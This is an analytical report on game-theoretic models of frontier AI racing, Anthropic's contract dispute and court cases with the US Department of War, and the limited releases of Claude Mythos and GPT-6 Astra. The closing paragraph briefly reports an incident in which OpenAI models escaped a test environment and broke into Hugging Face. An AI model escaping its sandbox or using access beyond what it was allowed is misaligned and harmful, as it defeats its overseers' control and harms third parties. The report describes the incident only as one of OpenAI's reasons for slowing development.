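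The starting position matters too. With the same numbers, suppose the developers are already above the threshold. They could pause together until safety catches up, earning their current profits but still risking a disaster. Pausing is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 6.7 months. If safety is further behind than that, both would rather race, even though they might have preferred a deal to pace a year earlier, when the gap was smaller.

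Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.06 and 0.10, because developers then give up less growth by pacing. A higher hazard also favours pacing in this model. But the developers count only their own lost profits, so a race can be better for both of them at a hazard of 0.14 a year, which few members of the public would accept.

### Racing against a common rule

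*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule would slow a race in one scenario with three developers. The race spans a "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to devote to capability research throughout the takeoff, and uses the rest to serve customers.

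Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of delay cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay also means living longer with dangerous systems, but in Gan's main scenario the benefit from safety research is larger.

A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its ordinary business and one wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving first improves a developer's chances of winning the prize. With a one-year lead over two rivals that are tied, it wins 55% of the time. The common rule sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined payoff.

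| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule comes close to a ban on capability research. Takeoff still happens in under six years because the developers' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. The option in the last row may be closer to what companies could agree on, but it removes less than half of the danger.

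Why do racing developers go so much faster? Gan works out how much safety a developer must get from one more month of delay before it will accept that month. The measure is cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the takeoff, which is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, because the only cost of waiting is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A racing developer requires a reduction of 0.083, which is 33 times as much. With *N* developers, the requirement is

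*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where κ measures how much the contest rewards a month's lead and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Here *N* is 3, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5.

The term *Nr* reflects the shared danger. Each developer's research causes a third of the total hazard, but the developer counts only the harm to itself, so it needs three times as much safety to justify the same month's delay. That brings the requirement to 0.0075. The second term reflects the contest. A month's delay reduces a developer's chance of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075 to the requirement. Under a common rule this term disappears, because one developer still wins the prize however late they all finish.

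The share of the danger due to the contest depends on which effect is removed first. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the developers cut research to 0.33% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the contest continues but each developer counts all the hazard that its own research adds, research falls to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Ending the contest after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

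The results differ so much because the two effects, the prize for winning and developers' disregard for part of the hazard, multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Weakening either effect also greatly weakens the other, so a deal that shares the prize and a deal that makes developers pay for the danger they cause would each achieve much of what the other could.

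### What the numbers rest on

The 75% is an assumption. Gan takes it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and describes the numbers as a scenario. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes racing developers choose that share. That level is predictably high, since discounting and shared danger alone could not produce a race that fast. The model then calculates how far a given change would move the developers from that starting point.

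A lower starting risk changes the conclusions as well as the totals. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of that reduction if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average, so shared danger becomes the larger cause on average.

The calibration fails if the racing risk is below about 11.8%. Discounting and shared danger alone would then push the developers beyond a 50% research share, so no strength of contest could reproduce that share. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, report median estimates of 5% to 10%, below this threshold. Gan replies that those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed, which should carry more risk. That is reasonable, but how much risk to add is a matter of judgment.

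The calibration also fails when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Each month at a given level is then so dangerous that speeding up reduces exposure considerably, and a developer whose rivals spend 50% on capability research would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it can. If the contest keeps its original strength, the race continues even though the calibration fails, with all three developers spending the maximum of 95% on capability research.

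In Gan's model, developers would slow down, whether racing or following a common rule, only if safety research makes later systems safer. Without that effect, a delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. The model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff, which might give a developer another reason to shift computing power away from research.

### Slowing down alone

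A developer that cannot get an agreement might still slow down and hope that others follow. In Gan's scenario, this achieves little. If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

When one developer slows down, its rivals may not. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, which can make extra speed either more or less valuable to it. With three developers, a small cut in one developer's speed leads the others to slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's ordinary business, and to speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small cut does not change the rivals' speed.

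Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level, sooner and making it safer. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convince the others that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down too, and all may end up better off.

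In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a slowdown succeeds depends on what the follower does next. In their example, the leader holds at the safety threshold until the follower catches up. If both then pace, the danger never returns. If the follower keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to make it race.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks could therefore be a good opening move or a small sacrifice that gained nothing. There is little public evidence about whether rivals believed in the delay or changed their own plans, which would help distinguish the two.

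### Publishing findings and auditing safety

Gan considers two changes to the race short of a speed limit. One is an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All developers then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Any developer's research also brings all of them closer to the dangerous stages, so each developer weighs the danger against the benefit as someone setting a common rule would. Research falls to the coordinated level of 0.06% without anyone agreeing on a pace.

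This result is surprising, since open release normally helps followers catch up. It also depends heavily on openness being "ideal". A developer that publishes with a lag keeps a lead for that long, and one that keeps some research private again has a reason to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the findings too. The result does not apply directly to open-weight releases, because a company can publish a model's parameters while keeping secret how it made them.

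The other change is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because it leaves each developer free to choose its speed and does not reduce the reward for arriving first. It could still make the race safer. If audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though research would rise from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

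When safety research becomes more productive in Gan's model, developers race faster because speed is less dangerous, and this cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The same could happen under any agreement that improves safety without limiting how fast developers move, including one that sets common testing standards.

The prediction about the Accord follows almost directly from how Gan represents it, as an agreement that changes no developer's payoff and so cannot change any developer's speed. If auditors' reports led customers, insurers or governments to penalise a reckless developer, payoffs would change and the prediction might too. Gan notes that the model does not cover how well the monitoring would work.

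### More competitors

A deal among three developers may fail because a fourth is free to race, and each additional competitor can make the race more dangerous. Gan finds that two racing developers would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three would devote 50%, with a 75% chance, and four or five would devote the maximum of 95%, with an 81% chance. The share rises because each developer in a larger race bears less of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from.

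In this comparison, each new developer brings its own computing power, but the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, developers may respond by doing less research. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model what happens when a fixed amount of industry resources is divided among more firms. In their model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. They find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. A cautious public competitor can too, because private firms may respond by taking more care. The effect of an entrant therefore depends on its aims as well as on the number of firms already in the race.

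Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, they may put some of the extra resources into safety, making a disaster less likely. This complicates proposals to slow AI by restricting computing power, because a cap could make firms in a concentrated industry less careful.

Polborn (2025) reached the opposite result in a model where competitors risk a common disaster to win a prize, as in the wartime race for nuclear weapons. In this model, the danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. All competitors choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless one determines which levels can be stable. If that is right, a deal that left out one reckless developer would achieve little, even if it bound all the others.

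### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms may race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well race and hope to win. They suggest that this explains why executives call for regulation while investing billions, because a rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each to race.

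Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends this logic. Two players, which he thinks of mainly as states, decide whether to deploy an AGI first or let the other do so. Suppose that deploying lowers a player's payoff by 8 and has an 80% chance of being safe, that a safe AGI raises the deployer's payoff by 20, and that a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 100.

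- Deploying first gives 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12.
- Letting the rival deploy first gives −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Each side expects to lose 12 if it deploys and 20 if it waits, so it prefers to deploy. Raising the loss from a catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 adds the same 180 to both expected losses, so deploying is still better by 8.

With these numbers, deploying beats waiting whenever the prize is worth more than 10, but it has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the upper limit without changing the lower one.

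The calculation changes if the players disagree about how safe each of them is. Suppose one believes its rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe. It then loses 30 instead of 20 by letting the rival go first, so its incentive to hurry grows by 10. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to build AGI first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has presented his company as a safer or better alternative to its rivals.

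Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to deploy. If the loser received a quarter of it, deploying and waiting would both give a payoff of −16, and with any larger share waiting would be better. Tan also considers requiring a deposit that a player would forfeit by deploying an AGI without a safety certificate. To remove the distortion completely, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a global disaster, though a smaller deposit would still have some effect.

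### Assumptions behind the disagreements

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that enough danger will stop a race, while Tan concludes that no amount will, mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival. In Tan's model, the rival deploys if the player waits, so waiting avoids no risk. If the rival would wait too, waiting would give 0 instead of −20, and a player who expected to lose 12 by deploying would not deploy. Tan contrasts his result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study players that have not yet decided whether to race. For these players, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

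The two views may fit different stages of the same competition. During ordinary development, a company can speed up, slow down and react to its rivals many times, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan describes a final, irreversible step that a company takes when a rival is about to do the same. If so, an agreement on pace reached early could be much harder to keep near the end.

The value of second place also differs widely between the models. It is almost nothing in Tan's main case, whereas Gan's developers each keep a business if they lose the prize, and both of Fudenberg and Koh's developers go on earning. Developers behind the leader do sell their models today, so Tan's assumption describes the present market poorly. It could become more accurate if a small lead in automated research grew into a permanent advantage.

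The models differ on whose restraint reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable developer, so a pause by a follower makes nobody safer. In Gan's model, each developer's research adds to the danger. If the danger comes from the most capable model and the followers keep going, a leader's pause could lose its effect within months, because leads are short.

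Finally, the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the hazard, as do those in Gan's, but real developers may not. In the earlier example, racing with a hazard of 0.2 is worth 3.3 times current annual profit and pacing is worth 4 times. If A believes in that hazard, it gains about eight months' profit from an agreement to pace. If B instead puts the hazard at 0.05, it values racing at 6.7 times its annual profit and would want 32 months' profit in compensation for pacing. If the two are the same size, that is four times the most A could pay without losing from the deal.

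## Disputed uses: a customer who can turn to a rival

A model with one buyer and two sellers shows when a developer can keep a restriction that its customer dislikes.

### A buyer and two sellers

Suppose an AI system is worth 100 a year to a buyer, or 90 if the contract bans certain uses. Either version costs the buyer 60. If only one developer sells such a system and insists on the ban, the buyer accepts, because a gain of 30 is better than nothing.

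Now a rival offers an equally good system at the same price without the ban. This outside option would gain the buyer 40, compared with 30 from the first developer, so the first developer must cut its price by 10, drop the ban or lose the sale. If the rival imposed the same ban, the buyer would gain 30 from either developer and the ban would remain.

Switching costs can also protect the ban. If moving to the rival costs 15, the buyer gains only 25 there in the first year, so it stays if it considers only that year. But it would pay the 15 only once, while the ban costs it 10 every year, so a buyer that expects to use the system for more than 18 months does better to move. Better quality protects the ban for longer. If the first developer's system is worth 12 a year more than its rival's, the buyer stays until the rival catches up.

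The developer's response depends on how much it cares about the ban. Suppose supplying the system costs it 45, leaving a profit of 15, and let *k* be the value it places on the reputation, staff or clear conscience it would lose by dropping the ban. Dropping the ban leaves it with 15 − *k*, and cutting the price leaves it with 5. It therefore drops the ban if *k* is below 10 and prefers the discount if *k* is higher. The discount fails if the rival cuts its price too.

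The rival also has to decide whether to sell without the ban. Suppose the price is fixed at 60, *k* is the same for both developers, and each has an even chance of making the sale when their terms match. If both keep the ban, each earns 7.5 on average. If only one drops it, that developer is sure to make the sale and earns 15 − *k*.

| Cost of dropping the ban (*k*) | Best response | Type of game |
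|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5 | Drop the ban whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7.5 to 15 | Do what the rival does | Stag hunt |
| Above 15 | Keep the ban whatever the rival does | No conflict, and the ban survives |

A government can make a threat that an ordinary customer cannot. A developer with a *k* of 20 would rather lose the sale than drop the ban, since dropping it would leave the developer 5 worse off. If the government can impose a penalty of more than 5 for refusing, the developer does better by giving in. The threat worsens the developer's disagreement point, and it can work even without a rival seller. It is more believable with one because the government could then buy elsewhere.

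### What each side wanted

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed public account of the talks between Anthropic and the Department of War. In it, Judge Rita Lin drew on the two sides' emails and on testimony that the government did not dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

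In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services permit any lawful use. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant retreating from a published policy, and other suppliers could have asked for the same exemption.

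Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he objected that the law already lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

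The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the ban would have blocked little that the department wanted to do, and its real objection was to needing a supplier's permission. Michael later testified that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic had said the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception. He described this as an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

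### Threats and penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

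At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and agencies like it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal measures were narrower. A letter dated 3 March, which Anthropic received the next day, excluded it from supplying the department's national security systems. Hegseth made a second determination on 3 March under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the prohibition to contractors' work for the department.

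Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the 2025 agreement. But Anthropic expected to lose much less, so its refusal does not imply the very high *k* that an expected loss of that size would. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that the law allowed the department to restrict the use of Claude only in the department's own contracts, and promised to challenge any designation in court.

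The government may also have been thinking about other suppliers. Scientific American reported that, before the talks collapsed, an unnamed official told Axios the administration would make sure Anthropic paid "a price for forcing our hand like this". A buyer that only wanted different terms could have cancelled the contract and gone elsewhere. Punishing the first company to refuse has some immediate downside for the buyer, but it may make the next company less likely to refuse.

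### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department to deploy its models on classified systems. It published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added more language on surveillance on 2 March. OpenAI named the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

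| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, subject to the limits below |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data (added 2 March) |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
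| Enforcement | The contract, with no view of how the department uses the model | The contract, plus cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker as written, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons but gives no date for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a person must be in control.

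The March addition's surveillance terms cover the purchased data that worried Amodei. They apply to deliberate surveillance and are to be read "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves some room for dispute. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

OpenAI claimed that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. It pointed to how the limits are enforced. The contract allows access only through the cloud, and OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself. If OpenAI is right about what such weapons need, this restriction would be a stronger protection than a clause that gives the supplier no way to check compliance. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's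 safety layer "safety theater". After the memo leaked, he used *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to apologise for the memo's tone and to say that it did not reflect his considered views.

Much less is public about Google and xAI. Neither Lin's account of the negotiations nor OpenAI's statement gives the terms either company accepted. Hegseth's January order would require any new contract with them to permit all lawful uses, but OpenAI's contract contains that permission and also sets several limits. The permission alone therefore doesn't establish that Google and xAI sold the department an unrestricted system.

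### Did support from rivals change the department's alternatives?

OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer every AI developer the same terms and to try to resolve the department's dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Companies don't usually give this much support to a competitor that has just lost a customer.

But the department could now buy from OpenAI, and that mattered more to its bargaining position than OpenAI's opinion of the designation. To protect Anthropic's restrictions, OpenAI would have had to insist on equally strict terms or refuse to sell. Competition law determines whether rivals could agree to do that.

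OpenAI's own limits made it a less attractive alternative than a supplier with none. In the model, if those limits reduce the value of the rival's system from 100 to 95, the buyer gains 35 from the rival instead of 40, and the first developer needs a discount of only 5 to keep the sale. If the department had offered OpenAI's terms to everyone, Anthropic could also have returned without having to accept "all lawful uses" with no further protection. OpenAI said it hoped Anthropic would consider the terms.

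Some of the rivals' employees supported Anthropic in court. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned in a brief that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating how AI could be misused. On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief in the Washington case "in their personal capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

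The employees could not bind their employers, so the department had the same suppliers after the briefs as before. Staff could still affect a future deal by making a company fear resignations if it dropped a restriction. That fear would raise *k*, but in the model a higher *k* changes the company's decision only if it crosses one of the thresholds. OpenAI added its language on surveillance 11 days before the March brief, so the brief cannot have prompted the change.

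### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the president's order and Hegseth's measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it and had given it no chance to respond first. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description.

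The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

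The judges also disagreed about how much the restrictions could affect military operations. Lin treated them as contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The appeals court noted that Claude had refused some requests from government users, and reasoned that Anthropic could train a model to follow its restrictions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The refusals were weak evidence of how Claude would behave in military use. In the incident that the government stressed in the California case, a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

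Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 3 December. The FASCSA exclusion therefore remained in force, while Lin's judgment blocked the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

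A rehearing could improve Anthropic's disagreement point by reducing the penalty for refusing the department's terms, but the department could still buy from another supplier.

### Should a supplier limit lawful government use?

One argument for the department is accountability, because voters can remove a president and legislators can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Another is that a military needs to know that a supplier's system it depends on will work in an emergency. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

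On the other view, choosing what to sell is an ordinary commercial freedom, and a customer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that under the majority's ruling a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

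Both sides therefore accept that Anthropic could refuse to sell and that the department could refuse to buy. They disagree about whether a supplier may attach conditions to a sale, and whether the government may penalise a supplier that insists on them. Anthropic's restriction on weapons is the easier one to defend, because a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail in some use has good reason to exclude that use. Anthropic wanted to restrict surveillance because it thought the law was out of date, but this meant asking the customer to give up uses that might be legal. Critics can fairly reply that changing the law is a job for Congress.

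The number of suppliers matters to both arguments. When an elected government has many equally good alternatives, one company's restriction hardly limits what the government can do, and there is little reason to punish the company for it. If every frontier developer imposed the same restriction, it would work, but a handful of companies would then be denying the government a lawful use of the technology, so the accountability objection is strongest when restrictions are most effective.

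### How well the model fits

The model correctly predicts that Anthropic would have trouble keeping its restrictions once the department could buy elsewhere. But competition may not have removed the restrictions altogether. The department rejected a supplier that wanted two fixed exceptions and accepted one that tied its limits mostly to existing law. A model that treats a restriction as either present or absent does not capture this compromise.

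The department faced switching costs, as the model predicts. Even while denouncing Anthropic, the government gave the department about six months to replace Claude. In April, Anthropic began offering its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA was soon deploying it. The NSA was one of the agencies that OpenAI's contract left out. This suggests that a buyer may return to a supplier it has tried to exclude if the product is hard to replace. However, cyber defence was never one of the disputed uses, so this does not show that better quality could have saved the two restrictions.

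Price did not have the role in this dispute that it has in the model. On 5 March, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at "nominal cost" for as long as the transition required. Because that offer was meant for the handover, it may be weak evidence of what a discount could have achieved earlier, but nothing in Lin's account suggests that the two sides ever negotiated over price. If the department objected to a private veto on principle, no realistic discount would have compensated it.

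Anthropic also weakened its own position in a way that a purely commercial seller would not. Before and after the break, Amodei lowered the department's switching costs by offering to help it move to another provider. He said he wanted to avoid disrupting military operations. The offer helped Anthropic in court, where Lin cited it as a reason to doubt that the company had tried to "strong-arm" the department in the private talks.

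The designation fits the model only if the model includes a penalty, and even then the timing is odd. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. A threat is most useful before the other side decides, but the government carried this one out while its own negotiator still expected a deal. Lin concluded that the government was pursuing both a contract and a public punishment. The appeals court's majority held instead that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term. That account is closer to ordinary bargaining, but it does not explain why the talks continued.

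## Release decisions when a rival may release first

Holding back a dangerous model, like restricting a customer's uses, protects the public only until a rival sells something similar. A developer can release the model to everyone, release it to selected users, delay it until better safeguards are ready, or abandon the release.

### When holding back is worth it

Suppose a developer needs six months to build safeguards for a finished model. Selling the model now would earn 10 a month, but misuse would do harm that the developer values at 15 a month. If a rival starts selling an equally dangerous model during the delay, the harm happens anyway. By waiting, the developer then loses 15 a month in earnings instead of 10, because some of its existing customers leave for the rival.

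The developer should hold back if the harm avoided before the rival's release exceeds the profit lost by waiting.

| Rival releases after | Harm avoided | Profit lost over six months | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90 | 60 | Hold back |
| 4 months | 60 | 70 | Release |
| 2 months | 30 | 80 | Release |

As the rival gets closer to release, the safety benefit of holding back shrinks and the commercial cost grows. In this example, holding back is worthwhile only if the rival is more than four and a half months from release.

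A developer that can end its delay on the day the rival releases is in a better position. Each month of delay avoids 15 in harm and gives up 10 in profit, a net gain of 5, so the developer can hold back however close the rival is. But it also gives up its head start. If it then loses another 15 from customers it would have won, the monthly gains exceed that loss only when the rival is more than three months from release.

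A limited release reduces what the developer loses by delaying a full release. Suppose selected users pay 4 a month and their use creates expected harm of 1 a month. Compared with a full release, the developer loses 6 a month in revenue and avoids expected harm of 14. The net gain of 8 a month makes up for the lost head start in just under two months. The developer loses the most from shelving a model if it is the only product, but little if a good predecessor is already on sale and a successor is coming soon.

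The calculation depends on how much of the harm the developer counts. If it counts only a third, it puts the harm at 5 a month and releases at once, although the public would want it to wait. The rival's safeguards matter too, because if the rival's model is well protected, most of the danger can still be avoided. Neither developer knows the other's release date. A developer that expects its rival to release in four months may decide to release in three, and a rival that foresees this may release even earlier.

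### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Fortune (2026), the company was concerned that the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

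Anthropic's named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Google Cloud offered the model to a select group of its own customers. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among the named partners.

Giving a competitor access is consistent with the safety motive, since a flaw in Google's software endangers the public no matter who finds it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), priority went to companies and open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of users. But Google could also learn what a rival's best model could do while most of the market had no access to it.

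Anthropic widened access during the roughly four-month delay that Amodei described. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, which had by then found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That is the best public evidence that holding back did some good, although the flaws may not all have been fixed.

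Anthropic did not make every Mythos model generally available after the delay. According to WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic had said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of that class at scale. Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners, and US export controls temporarily interrupted their access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5.1 was also limited to vetted organisations.

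In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 runs. AISI had used the same test on Mythos Preview. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, a rival had a model that could sometimes complete the attack less than eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

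Under the hold-back condition, keeping Mythos Preview from the public was therefore worth less in May than in April, though it may still have had some value. A laboratory test shows what a model can do, but OpenAI could still block ordinary users from using those capabilities. If its safeguards worked, releasing Mythos without restrictions would have added a danger that GPT-5.5 did not.

Later, in August, OpenAI made a similar case for a limited release, arguing that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was following Anthropic's example or had reached the same view independently.

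Commercial motives could have led Anthropic to the same decision. The limited release gave some of the world's largest technology buyers access to its model, and a model too dangerous for general sale attracts attention. If computing power was short, serving 50 organisations was also easier than serving everyone. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. To check whether it did so with Mythos, an outsider would need the launch date and sales forecasts Anthropic had before it recognised the risk.

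### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. It said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). With little or no human guidance, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

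On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the evidence about Astra, and an incident in July when other OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

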